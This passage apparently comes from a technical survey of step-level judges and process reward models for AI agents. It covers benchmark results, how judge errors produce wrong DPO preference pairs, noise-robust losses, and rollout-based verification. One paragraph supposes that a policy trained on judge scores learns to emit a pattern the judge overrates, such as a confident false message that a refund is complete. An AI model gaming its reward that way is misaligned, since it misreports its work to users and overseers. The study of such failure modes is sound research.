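| Qwen3 30B | 37.7% | 47.2% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3 30B, extended reasoning | 35.9% | 49.1% | 50.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2% | 45.3% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, extended reasoning | 56.6% | 54.7% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.6% | 54.7% | 58.5% |

The two-stage rule beat the outcome judgement alone for all five judges. But a majority vote among the eight attempts, which needs no judge, reached 49.1%. With the first Qwen3 model, the two-stage rule did worse than both the majority vote and the share of correct steps. With DeepSeek-V3.2 in its ordinary mode, it tied the majority vote.

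The test also appears to have only 53 tasks, since every percentage is a multiple of 1/53. Gemini's gain from 56.6% to 58.5% is therefore a single task. The largest gain over the outcome judgement, for the Qwen3 model with extended reasoning, is eight tasks. At least one of the eight attempts was right for 77.4% of the tasks, so even the best judge missed a correct attempt on many tasks.

### Newer judges

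These models were current in early 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since. The later results on agent steps show progress, but none cover the leading models of late 2026.

In September 2026, *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* reported results on both mathematics and agent tasks. Its method rewards a judge only for correctly predicting whether the whole attempt succeeded. The judge writes out its reasoning before predicting, and checking the steps helps it predict the result, so training also makes it better at judging steps. This raised a 4-billion-parameter judge from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench, which covers mathematics, but only from 43.7% to 49.1% in first-error accuracy on AgentProcessBench. The two scales differ slightly, but not nearly enough to explain the gap.

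The paper's analysis suggests this is because a judge needs to learn less about steps to predict the outcome when the step labels reveal less about it. In mathematics, knowing which steps are right is nearly enough to tell whether the answer is right. But an agent can break a rule and still pass the outcome check, or act sensibly throughout and fail because a website is down.

Computer-use agents, which work through screenshots, clicks and typing, are harder still to judge. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people label all 5,634 steps of agents' attempts at 278 tasks across 177 applications. Only about 500 steps were wrong, so a judge that passed every step would be about 91% accurate without finding a single error. They therefore scored judges on how well they identified the wrong steps. The best system found 43.0% of them, and 48.7% of the steps it flagged were wrong,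 for an F1 of 45.7. On whole trajectories, a system using GPT-5.5 reached an F1 of 77.9, not far below a human expert's 82.2. Wan and colleagues deliberately kept tasks where the screenshots left the outcome unclear, so typical tasks should be easier to judge.

*Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports better figures on CUARewardBench, which labels only key good and bad actions in desktop tasks. The numbers in the table are derived from the paper's recall and specificity. The prompts are two existing templates for step judges.

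| Judge | Good actions passed | Bad actions passed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompt A | 92.3% | 38.4% | 77.7% |
| GPT-5, prompt B | 64.8% | 14.0% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters, prompt A | 95.1% | 63.4% | 67.3% |
| Qwen3.6, prompt B | 69.8% | 28.0% | 70.8% |
| Qwen3.6 with grouped actions | 88.5% | 26.8% | 81.2% |

With the same model, changing the prompt more than halved the share of bad actions that passed, but it also led the model to reject many more good ones. The leniency in AgentProcessBench may therefore depend partly on its prompt, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show this trade-off.

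The grouped method splits a finished run into stretches that each serve one subgoal. It judges each action using the later actions in that stretch, then judges the stretch as a whole and revises that judgement using the full run. This helps because a click can open a document as intended, and only later does it become clear that the document was the wrong one. But the method needs the later actions, so it can't guide a search while the agent is still choosing actions.

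### Picking the better action

In other benchmarks, the judge chooses between possible actions at the same point, which is closer to how judges are used in search and preference labelling.

Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Shepherd*, trained a PRM for web tasks that first turns the user's request into a checklist of subgoals. After each proposed action, the PRM writes feedback and estimates, for each of the $L$ items, the probability that it is complete or in progress. The score is

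$$r = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\big[P_l(\text{complete}) + 0.5\,P_l(\text{in progress})\big]$$

If a refund checklist has four items and the PRM labels two complete, one in progress and one not started, each with probability 1, the score is 2.5/4, or about 0.63.

Kim and colleagues tested whether a judge ranks an expert's action above four rejected ones. On tasks from WebArena, a set of simulated websites, the 8-billion-parameter PRM ranked the expert's action first at every step in 85% of trajectories. GPT-4o did so in 15%, with or without a checklist. The WebArena results are all multiples of 5%, which suggests that the test included only about 20 trajectories. On the larger set of tasks from real websites, the PRM scored between 51% and 61%.

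The PRM also helped in live search. GPT-4o-mini completed 23.6% of 165 web tasks unaided and 34.6% when the PRM chose among five proposed actions at each step. When GPT-4o-mini judged its own proposals without a checklist, success fell to 15.8%, so using a weak judge can be worse than using none. The PRM's common mistakes included giving a low score to a scroll that would have revealed the needed information and adding checklist items for filters the website didn't have. These results, from May 2025, show that checklists and specialised training helped at the time, but the GPT-4o figures are a poor guide to what general models can do now.

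*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) has 984 pairs of actions for agents that call software tools. Some pairs contain a known correct action and a model's alternative at the same step. Others come from failed runs, where a language model identified the first mistake and proposed a correction. Three language models checked the pairs, and people reviewed some of the disputed ones. A judge guessing at random would pick the better action in 50% of pairs.

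| Judge | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM trained for tools, with reinforcement learning | 84.7 | 73.3 | 86.4 | 70.0 | 78.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.5 | 93.0 | 45.9 | 70.0 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5 | 87.3 | 82.5 | 44.1 | 83.7 | 74.4 |
| Math-Shepherd PRM | 59.3 | 33.6 | 53.0 | 57.7 | 50.9 |
| Web-Shepherd PRM | 52.0 | 64.0 | 37.5 | 43.4 | 49.2 |

PRMs trained for mathematics or web pages do about as well as guessing, so being good at judging one kind of step doesn't make a PRM good at judging another. The PRM trained for tools has the highest average, with only 4 billion parameters. But its lead comes entirely from BFCL, and its training data came from BFCL and ToolSandbox. On the other three sets it averages 76%, compared with about 85% for each of the two general models.

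The general models' BFCL scores are puzzling because both models scored below chance even though they helped check the labels. Some BFCL pairs depend on obscure limits of a tool, such as a copy command that works only within the current folder. Specialised training would teach those limits, but mistakes in the labels could also produce this pattern. The general models are from 2025, so their scores are also dated.

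Li and colleagues also used several judges to select among eight options on GTA and BFCL. Judges with higher benchmark accuracy improved the agent more, and those below 50% often made it worse.

### Outcome models in 14 subjects

In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether judging steps is better than judging the whole attempt, which the tests above did not measure. They trained four kinds of judge and compared them under the same conditions: outcome models and process models, each in a version that outputs a score directly and a version that writes out its reasoning first. The problems were multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects, including law and health.

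Among judges that output a score directly, the process model beat the outcome model in mathematics, as Lightman and colleagues had found, but the two did about equally well across the 14 subjects. The outcome model that writes out its reasoning was the best of the four judges, and the process model that does so was the worst. This held across solutions from five language models.

Lee and colleagues offer two explanations, one of which is label noise. The mathematics judges were trained on PRM800K's human labels, but a 70-billion-parameter language model labelled the steps in the 14 subjects. To test the effect of noise, Lee and colleagues flipped PRM800K's labels at random, varying both the share of solutions affected and the chance of a flip at each step. The process model that outputs a score directly got much worse, but the one that writes out its reasoning was not affected much.

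Label noise can't fully explain the results, because the more robust of the two process models did worst in the 14 subjects. Lee and colleagues attribute that model's failure to how they built its training data. They kept a written judgement only if all its step verdicts matched the labels. Long solutions rarely passed this filter, so the test solutions were far longer than those in the training data. Better labels and a looser filter kept more examples but didn't improve the results.

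Their other explanation is that longer solutions give a process model more chances to flag a sound step, and more often contain a mistake that the solver later repairs. As in Yang and colleagues' tests, process models did especially badly on repaired solutions, which made up 15.3% of the ProcessBench set, though this poor performance is again partly a matter of definition.

The comparison is the best available evidence that process models lose their advantage outside mathematics, but it doesn't cover agents. All the judged attempts are written solutions without tools, so no step in them takes an action such as cancelling an order.

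### Why long trajectories are harder

Suppose a judge wrongly flags a good step with probability $f$, and the developer rejects a trajectory if it contains any flag. If the judge's errors are independent, a flawless trajectory of $T$ steps passes with probability

$$\Pr(\text{pass}) = (1-f)^T$$

If a judge wrongly flags 5% of good steps ($f = 0.05$), a flawless 20-step trajectory passes 36% of the time and a flawless 50-step trajectory passes 8% of the time. To pass 90% of flawless 50-step trajectories, the judge could wrongly flag only about 0.2% of good steps.

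The verdict also becomes less informative. Suppose the judge catches a bad step half the time:

| Steps | Flawless trajectory rejected | Trajectory with one bad step rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 59% |
| 20 | 64% | 81% |
| 50 | 92% | 96% |

At 50 steps, a rejection is almost no evidence that anything went wrong.

A false-flag rate of 5% is realistic. In Shang and colleagues' test, Qwen3.6 with prompt A rejected 4.9% of good actions. The grouped method was more accurate overall but rejected 11.5% of them. At that rate, only 9% of flawless 20-step trajectories would pass with no step rejected. The benchmark includes only selected actions, so the false-flag rate across all steps may differ.

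A judge's errors are rarely independent. If it misunderstands a shop's rule, it will flag every step that follows the rule. In the extreme case, it flags every step in 5% of flawless trajectories and none in the rest, so 95% pass at any length. If the false-flag rate is instead 1% for half of the trajectories and 9% for the other half, the average is still 5%, but 31% of flawless 50-step trajectories pass, compared with 8% when the rate is 5% for all of them. This dependence raises the overall pass rate for flawless trajectories, but it concentrates the errors on particular kinds of task, where judging more trajectories won't average them out.

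Rejecting a trajectory when its minimum step score falls below a threshold is the same as rejecting it if any step is flagged. A more tolerant rule could reject a trajectory only if the judge flags more than 10% of its steps. If the judge wrongly flags each correct step with 5% probability, independently of the others, this rule passes 92% of flawless 20-step trajectories and 96% of flawless 50-step ones. But like averaging the scores, it also passes many trajectories with one disastrous step. Using only the last score avoids counting the same kind of error many times, but it makes the verdict depend on a single estimate.

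In Lee and colleagues' experiments, using the minimum, mean, product or last of the step scores gave nearly the same results. One likely reason is that their process reward models were trained on labels that stop at the first error, so an early low score tends to be followed by more low scores. Another may be that selection compares attempts at the same question, which are often similar in length.

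They also prove that, if errors at different steps are only loosely related, the expected squared error in a process model's log score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. For outcome models, they derive a limit that doesn't depend on length, but they have to assume that the model's error variance is bounded. The supporting data are mixed. The process model that writes out its reasoning gained less over a majority vote in subjects with longer solutions, with a correlation of −0.61 between length and gain. For the process model that outputs a score directly, the correlation was only −0.06.

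Judges also make many errors on agent tasks when they evaluate whole trajectories instead of single steps. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on pairs of complete tool-use trajectories, and the best judge averaged 70.0% accuracy. Accuracy dropped sharply on the longest inputs, and several judges did worse than chance beyond 32,000 tokens. Some also rewarded needless tool calls and repeated attempts at a failed call, both of which make a trajectory longer.

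Trajectory length can raise scores as well as lower them. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) scored 500 software-engineering runs every ten steps with a judge designed to compare attempts at the same step. The mean score rose from 0.43 at step 10 to 0.85 at step 100, even though the runs' final results were the same. Developers therefore need to measure which way length biases their own judge before they compare trajectories of different lengths.

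### Trajectories that the judge helps to produce

All of these benchmarks measure accuracy on trajectories collected in advance. The AgentProcessBench trajectories come from five models, and a newer agent may make mistakes that none of them made.

A judge's rare errors can also matter more in use than in a benchmark. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 contains a useless pattern that the judge scores above everything else, such as a confident message that the refund is complete. In a benchmark of 1,000 trajectories, the pattern lowers the judge's accuracy by about a tenth of a percentage point. If the developer keeps the highest-scoring of eight attempts, that attempt will contain the pattern 0.8% of the time, rising to 23% with 256 attempts. The live searches with Web-Shepherd and the selection tests in ToolPRMBench capture a little of this effect, because the judge's choices determine their results.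 However, they leave the policy unchanged, whereas a policy trained on the scores could learn to produce the pattern every time.

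## How a judge's errors become wrong preference pairs

When a judge scores two actions in the wrong order, preference training teaches the policy to favour the worse one.

### From two scores to a training pair

In the refund example, the agent chooses between confirming the item with the customer and cancelling it immediately. The higher-scoring action becomes the chosen one ($a^+$) and the other becomes the rejected one ($a^-$). The pair records only the order, so a score gap of 0.02 counts as much in training as a gap of 0.60.

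DPO then adjusts the policy $\pi_\theta$ to lower the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(a^+,a^-) = -\log\sigma(u), \qquad u = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^+\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+\mid h)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^-\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-\mid h)}\right]$$

Here $h$ is the prefix, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy from before training. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to that copy.

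At the start of training, $u = 0$ and the loss is 0.69. Suppose $\beta = 0.5$, the judge prefers confirming, and training raises the probability of confirming from 0.4 to 0.6 while lowering that of cancelling from 0.4 to 0.2. Then $u$ is 0.5 × (0.41 + 0.69) = 0.55, and the loss falls to 0.46. If the judge had preferred cancelling, the same loss would have pushed the policy just as hard towards cancelling.

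### How often the order is wrong

Suppose confirming is truly better by $d$, on a scale that covers the shop's rules as well as the result. The judge's two scores have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation $s$. The difference between the errors then has standard deviation $s\sqrt2$, and the pair comes out reversed whenever that difference outweighs $d$:

$$\Pr(\text{reversed}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{s\sqrt2}\right)$$

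where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $d = 0.10$ and $s = 0.15$, the judge reverses 32% of pairs.

| True gap $d$ | $s = 0.05$ | $s = 0.15$ | $s = 0.30$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 24% | 41% | 45% |
| 0.10 | 8% | 32% | 41% |
| 0.30 | under 0.1% | 8% | 24% |

An error of 0.15 is a reasonable assumption, since even a soft label from eight rollouts has a standard deviation of 0.18 when the chance of success is one half. However, reversals do less damage than one would expect from the percentages, because they are most common when the two actions are nearly equal and the choice matters little.

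Errors that shift both actions' scores by the same amount don't change which action ranks higher. A PRM trained on a strong agent's rollouts may overrate every continuation of a weak agent's half-finished refund by 0.65, but subtracting one score from the other removes the 0.65. Errors that are only partly shared partly cancel. If the errors in the two scores have a correlation of 0.8, the reversal rate in the example falls from 32% to 15%.

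A bias towards one kind of action doesn't cancel. Suppose the judge likes quick progress and overrates immediate cancellation by $b$ relative to confirming. The formula becomes

$$\Pr(\text{reversed}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d-b}{s\sqrt2}\right)$$

With $b = 0.25$, the judge reverses 76% of the pairs. Without random error, it would reverse all of them, so making the judge more consistent would make the preference data worse.

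### Picking the extremes and filtering by margin

Developers often sample more than two actions and pair the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. Suppose ten actions are equally good and the score errors have a standard deviation of 0.15. Error alone would then make the pair look like a clear preference, with an average gap of 0.46 between the two scores, compared with 0.17 if only two actions were sampled.

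This selection also favours the actions the judge scores least accurately. Suppose two of the ten equally good actions are of an unfamiliar kind, with an error of 0.30, and the other eight have an error of 0.10. The unfamiliar actions are a fifth of the candidates, but one of them gets the top score about half the time, and one gets the bottom score equally often. They therefore supply a large share of both the chosen and the rejected actions.

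A common remedy is a margin filter, which drops pairs whose scores differ by less than a minimum gap. Its effect depends on the kind of error. The table shows the refund example with a minimum gap of 0.30, $d = 0.10$ and $s = 0.15$.

| Judge's errors | Reversed, all pairs | Reversed, after the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Random only | 32% | 15% |
| Random, plus a bias of 0.25 towards cancelling | 76% | 93% |

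With random errors, the filter keeps 20% of the pairs and halves the reversal rate, because a large gap is more likely to reflect a real difference. With the bias, the largest gaps are mostly those where the bias and the random error point the same way. The filter therefore discards many of the pairs that random error had put in the right order, and almost all the remaining pairs are in the wrong order.

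### What DPO learns from noisy pairs

Even correct labels can differ between similar situations, for example because some customers have already said clearly which item they mean. Let $\eta$ be the share of correct labels that favour confirming. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, show that the DPO loss is lowest at

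$$u = \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

If $\eta = 0.9$, the policy should learn log-odds of 2.20. If 20% of the labels flip at random, the observed share becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and the learned log-odds shrink to 1.05. With $\beta = 0.5$, clean labels would multiply the policy's odds of confirming rather than cancelling by 81, while the noisy labels multiply them by 8. The policy still moves in the right direction, as it would at any random flip rate below 50%.

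This calculation assumes that the policy is trained on enough similar pairs for the flips to average out. A large model trained on a few pairs can also memorise individual flips.

One-sided errors are worse. Let $\varepsilon_1$ be the flip rate when confirming is better and $\varepsilon_2$ the rate when cancelling is better. The observed share of labels in favour of confirming is

$$q = (1-\varepsilon_1)\,\eta + \varepsilon_2\,(1-\eta)$$

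If the judge flips half of the labels that should favour confirming and none of the others, only 45% of all labels are wrong. But $q$ is then 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and the learned log-odds are −0.20, so the policy learns to prefer cancelling. If the same number of errors were spread randomly across all labels, $q$ would be 0.54 and the policy would still correctly learn to prefer confirming.

When the errors are one-sided, more data makes the problem worse. With 100 such pairs, there is about a 13% chance that most labels favour confirming, but with 10,000 pairs the chance is practically zero. As with calibration, a good overall average can hide such errors if they all fall on one kind of action.

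### Correcting for a known flip rate

If labels flip at random and the developer knows the rate $\varepsilon$, the loss can undo the noise on average. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, use

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}(a^+,a^-) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(a^+,a^-) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(a^-,a^+)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The second term subtracts some of the loss for the opposite order. To see why this works, let $L_1$ be the ordinary loss for the true order and $L_2$ the loss for the reversed one. The training data contain the true order with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and the reversed order with probability $\varepsilon$, so the expected value is

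$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)L_1-\varepsilon L_2\big]+\varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)L_2-\varepsilon L_1\big]}{1-2\varepsilon} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}\,L_1 = L_1$$

The terms in $L_2$ cancel, which leaves the loss on clean data. In the refund example, the correction turns the observed share of 0.74 back into (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.9.

The correction makes training more sensitive to chance. Chowdhury and colleagues show that, for a simplified class of policies and data that cover the possible actions well, robust DPO needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO on clean data, where $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%.

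Robust DPO was tested by training GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. With 40% of the labels flipped, robust DPO reached a mean reward of 0.99, the same as ordinary DPO on clean data. On the flipped labels, ordinary DPO reached 0.88, and conservative DPO, which treats every label as only partly certain, reached 0.83. That fits the theory, because flipped labels already shrink the learned preference and softening the labels shrinks it further. In the refund example, softening would lower the log-odds from 1.05 to 0.59.

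Qu and colleagues ran a larger comparison with a 7-billion-parameter model on summaries and dialogue. They flipped 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels and had GPT-5.1 compare each method's outputs with those of ordinary DPO. A score of 1 means a method wins as often as it loses, and 2 means it always wins.

| Method | Summaries, at 20% / 30% / 40% flips | Dialogue, at 20% / 30% / 40% flips |
|---|---|---|
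| Conservative DPO | 0.78 / 0.76 / 0.85 | 0.79 / 0.79 / 0.91 |
| Robust DPO | 1.33 / 1.41 / 1.41 | 1.25 / 1.33 / 1.22 |
| Learned weights | 1.48 / 1.53 / 1.50 | 1.45 / 1.61 / 1.24 |

The last row is their own method, in which a small network learns how much weight to give each pair. The network learns without clean labels, by favouring weights that keep the policy's preferences the same when the prompt is machine-translated into Chinese and back. On summaries with 20% flips, it gave correct pairs a mean weight of 0.72 and flipped pairs 0.33. On dialogue with 40% flips, the weights were nearly equal, at 0.52 and 0.50.

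Both teams created noise by flipping labels at random, but a judge's errors are not random. A random flip stands out because it is inconsistent with similar pairs. If a judge always favours quick cancellation, its errors are consistent with one another, and rewording the prompt would probably not remove them.

Robust DPO can amplify a one-sided bias. The judge above gets 45% of the labels wrong, all in favour of cancelling. If the developer measures the flip rate correctly and sets $\varepsilon = 0.45$, the corrected share in favour of confirming is (0.45 − 0.45)/0.10 = 0. Ordinary DPO would learn a slight preference for the wrong action, but robust DPO would keep strengthening that preference without limit. Using separate flip rates for the two directions would recover the true share of 0.9, but estimating them requires checked examples of each kind of pair.

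### Comparing actions by rollouts

*Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* (Xiong, Song et al., 2024) describes IPR, an early agent pipeline that compares actions through rollouts instead of using a learned judge. The agent follows a successful GPT-4 trajectory up to some step and then acts on its own. IPR estimates the value of the agent's action and of GPT-4's action at that step, using five rollouts for each. If the agent's action scores lower by more than a set margin, and its run also ends with a worse result, the two continuations form a preference pair. The pair covers everything from that step to the end of the task, so it still spreads some credit over later steps.

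With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 agent, IPR averaged 69.4 on a simulated web shop, a database task and household chores. A method that compares only whole trajectories averaged 66.4.

Xiong and colleagues also checked the order of their web-shop pairs against a hand-written scoring rule, and up to 82% agreed. Agreement was probably lower in the training data, because they measured that figure with a minimum gap of 0.35 but trained the web-shop agent on pairs with a gap as small as 0.01, where reversals should be more common.

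Replacing the rollouts with a learned reward model, trained on 70,000 actions that rollouts had scored, lowered the web-shop result from 71.3 to 68.9. This was still above the 67.4 of the whole-trajectory method. The learned model took less computation to use than rollouts, but it lost more than half of their gain over that method.

### Pairs from a prompted judge

Luo, Cobbley and colleagues (2025) used no rollouts in *DPO Learning with LLMs-Judge Signal for Computer Use Agents*. For each screenshot and instruction, a 2-billion-parameter agent proposed ten next actions, and GPT-4o graded them from 0 to 100. One set of pairs ranked the reference answer above every proposal graded below 80. A second set compared the proposals with each other.

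Training on both sets raised success on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 computer tasks, from 6.9% to 9.3% when the agent could take 15 steps, a gain of about nine tasks. With 50 steps, success fell from 8.8% to 8.2%, although hardware failures disrupted some of those runs.

GPT-4o had the reference answer in its prompt, so the experiment is weak evidence about a judge that must work without one. In the first set of pairs, the judge only decided which proposals were bad enough to include. The reference always ranked first, so a pair could be wrong only if the proposal was at least as good as the reference. The second set depended more on the judge and gave a smaller gain with 15 steps, reaching 8.5% compared with 9.2% for the first set alone. The judge graded most proposals near zero, so many pairs in the second set probably ranked one bad action above another.

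### Letting the outcome set the direction

A developer with an outcome check can let the result decide which side wins and use the judge for something less risky. In mathematics, Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Step-DPO*, sample 32 solutions per problem and pair the four correct ones with the highest average PRM scores with the four incorrect ones with the lowest. The PRM's step scores $r_i$ then set how strongly training pushes on each step. In a rejected solution, step $i$ gets the weight

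$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{-\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma r_j}}$$

In a chosen solution, the minus signs disappear, so high-scoring steps get more weight. Suppose a rejected solution has steps scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the value used in the paper, the weights are 0.28, 0.30 and 0.42. With $\gamma = 5$, the last step gets 95% of the weight. If the PRM is wrong about that step, nearly all of the penalty falls on the wrong step. Xu and colleagues found that moderate values of $\gamma$ worked best.

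The method raised the strongest of the four models from 53.9% to 55.4% accuracy on the MATH problems, while training only on the first wrong step raised it to 54.9%. The gains are small, but a scoring error here can only shift weight between steps, not make training prefer an incorrect answer to a correct one.

*PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) combines the outcome and the judge differently, for an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. A PRM labels each step good or bad, and a tree search explores alternative steps from the same prefix. Each step's value is the average of the results further down the tree, plus 0.3 if the PRM labels the step good. Each result is scored from 0 to 1 by the answer's word overlap with the correct answer, with a discount for long runs.

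The higher-valued of two alternative steps becomes the chosen step in a preference pair. An outcome filter then keeps the pair only if the chosen side's answer scores at least 0.2 and beats the other side's by at least 0.2. The filter saved computation by cutting the data from 39,578 pairs to 15,877, but it did not improve the agent, which got 34.5% of answers exactly right with the filter and 34.7% without it.

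The PRM's contribution is harder to judge. Accuracy was 32.7% without the PRM. Raising the PRM's weight from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered accuracy to 31.4%, but a weight of 1.0 gave 33.4%. This uneven pattern suggests that chance differences between training runs account for part of the 1.8-point gain. The paper's significance tests don't cover those differences, only variation between questions.

There is better evidence that the PRM changed how the agent reaches its answers. When pairs were selected by outcome alone, 19.8% of the chosen trajectories were successful but flawed, and adding the PRM reduced this to 10.7%. After training, 26.8% of the agent's correct answers had at least one flawed step on the way, compared with 40.3% for the outcome-only version. However, the language model that counted the flaws had also labelled the PRM's training data, so the PRM and the count may both miss flaws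 that this model doesn't recognize.

Preference pairs can make a policy less accurate even when the chosen side has the better answer. In one failed experiment, Kim and colleagues took 1,456 questions that the agent had got wrong, added the PRM's written criticism to the prompt, and had the base model try again from the last sound step. The new pairs passed the same outcome filter. During training, the policy's agreement with the pair labels rose from 81% to 91%, but its accuracy on the test questions fell from 34.5% to 23.8%.

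The rewritten steps were full of comments on the criticism, which the agent never receives in normal use. DPO raises the probability of whatever distinguishes the chosen side from the rejected one, which here included the commentary. The filter checked only the answers, so it could not detect the change in style.

### Letting rollouts confirm the judge

*Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (Li, Zeng et al., 2026) uses a judge's scores only to pick candidate steps, and uses rollouts to determine which candidates enter the training data. The method, Critical Step Optimization, starts from failed runs of an 8-billion-parameter agent. At each step, Claude 3.7 Sonnet generates five alternative actions and then, prompted as a step judge, scores them and the agent's own action. A step becomes a candidate if the agent's action scores below 0.45 and at least one alternative scores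 above 0.65.

The agent then takes each high-scoring alternative and continues to the end of the task. If it succeeds, the alternative becomes the chosen action and the agent's original action becomes the rejected one. Because the agent finishes the task itself, every chosen action is one it can follow up successfully.

The researchers tested the parts of the method separately on 103 text-only questions from GAIA:

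| Training data | Pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 35.9% |
| Judge only | 4,126 | 43.6% |
| Rollouts only | 1,967 | 48.5% |
| Judge, then rollouts | 671 | 49.5% |

Most of the improvement over the judge alone comes from the rollouts, which add about six correct answers. Adding the judge to the rollouts gains only one more, a difference well within chance. The judge mainly saves work, since adding it gives the same accuracy with a third of the pairs and fewer rollouts. The full method used about 168 million tokens per round on top of the agent's ordinary runs, compared with 141 million when the judge scored every step without rollouts.

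Checking outcomes stops the judge from approving an alternative that never works. Li and colleagues say it eliminates the noise in the judge's scores, but a successful rollout only establishes that the alternative can succeed. The preference pair is correct only if the alternative is better than the original action.

Suppose the original action and each alternative lead to success half the time, and the original is in the data because its run happened to fail. The method gives each alternative one rollout, so each passes 50% of the time. If four alternatives at a step score highly, at least one passes 94% of the time, and with five this rises to 97%. A single alternative given four rollouts would also pass 94% of the time if one success were enough. Even if the alternatives succeed only 30% of the time, which makes them clearly worse than the original, at least one of five passes 83% of the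 time.

The real pass rate was lower, at 16%, if the 4,126 pairs the judge chose are the ones the rollouts then tested. At that rate, if five alternatives are all no better than the original, at least one would still pass 58% of the time.

These errors don't cancel out as random flips do, because the procedure always marks Claude's action as chosen and the agent's as rejected. When the two actions are equally good, the agent learns to imitate Claude for no benefit. An ablation suggests that imitating Claude's style explains some of the gain but not most of it. Accuracy was still 46.6% when both sides of each pair came from Claude, and 42.7% when both came from the agent.

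A stricter test would also rerun the original action. For example, it could run four rollouts of each action and require the alternative to succeed at least two more times than the original. If both actions have a 50% chance of success, the alternative would pass only 14% of the time. An alternative that raises the chance of success from 30% to 80% would pass 68% of the time. Each comparison would take eight rollouts instead of one.

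Even this test would approve a skipped confirmation, because the database check misses it.

### Errors over several rounds

Developers often repeat the procedure, using the trained policy to collect new pairs. Results tend to rise at first and may then fall. IPR's score in the web shop went from 63.6 after one round to 71.3 after four, and then to 68.1 after five. On household chores it peaked after three rounds. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the decline comes from overfitting to the training tasks. Another possible cause is that the agent doing the rollouts stayed fixed at its initial version, so the step values described an increasingly outdated agent.

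The DPO loss also allows a constant bias to build up over repeated rounds. Many pipelines, including Critical Step Optimization, replace the frozen copy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with the latest policy before each round, so each round's shift adds to the previous ones. If the judge's labels again favour confirming only 45% of the time, with $\beta = 0.5$, and the refund agent starts out equally likely to confirm or cancel, its chance of confirming is 40% after one round and 12% after five. If the pipeline kept the original copy throughout, the chance would stay at 40%. Correct preferences accumulate in the same way, which is one reason extra rounds help at first.

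As the policy drifts, the data also contain fewer chances to discover the error. At the start, half of the sampled action pairs contain one confirmation and one cancellation, but after five rounds only 21% do. Retraining the judge on pairs the old judge labelled doesn't help, because the new judge learns the same bias.

Checking the outcomes of new runs can break this loop for errors that affect the result. Critical Step Optimization collects new failures and runs new rollouts in every round. On the easiest GAIA questions, its accuracy reached 61.5% after two rounds and stayed there in the third. A method that compared whole trajectories was less accurate than the untrained agent by the third round, which Li and colleagues attribute to penalties on correct steps in failed runs.

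## Training agents when only the final result can be checked

Reinforcement learning can train an agent using only the outcome check, without preference pairs or step scores. The agent attempts a task, the check returns a 1 or a 0, and training makes the steps of successful attempts more likely. A judge's step scores are worth adding only where one number per attempt is too little for the agent to learn from.

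### When every rollout gets the same score

For each task, GRPO runs the agent $G$ times and gives every step of rollout $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{s_R}$$

where $R_i$ is the result of the outcome check for that rollout, and $\bar R$ and $s_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of all $G$ results. Training raises the probability of steps with a positive advantage and lowers that of steps with a negative one. If all the rollouts fail, every $R_i$ equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the agent learns nothing about the task from the outcome. The standard deviation is also 0 in that case, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator.

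If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, all $G$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^G$:

| Success rate | All 8 fail | All 16 fail | All 64 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 20% | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% |

Differences in difficulty between tasks make this worse. If an agent solves half of its tasks 10% of the time and never solves the other half, its average success rate is still 5%, but in 72% of groups of eight attempts, every attempt fails.

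In *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a simulated household, and WebShop, a simulated shop. Before training, the model solved only 7.6% of the test tasks in ALFWorld and 4.4% in WebShop. In the first round of training, all eight rollouts failed for 9 of 16 ALFWorld tasks and 14 of 16 WebShop tasks. A stronger agent would rarely fail all eight rollouts, since at a success rate of 60% that happens in fewer than 1 in 1,000 groups of eight.

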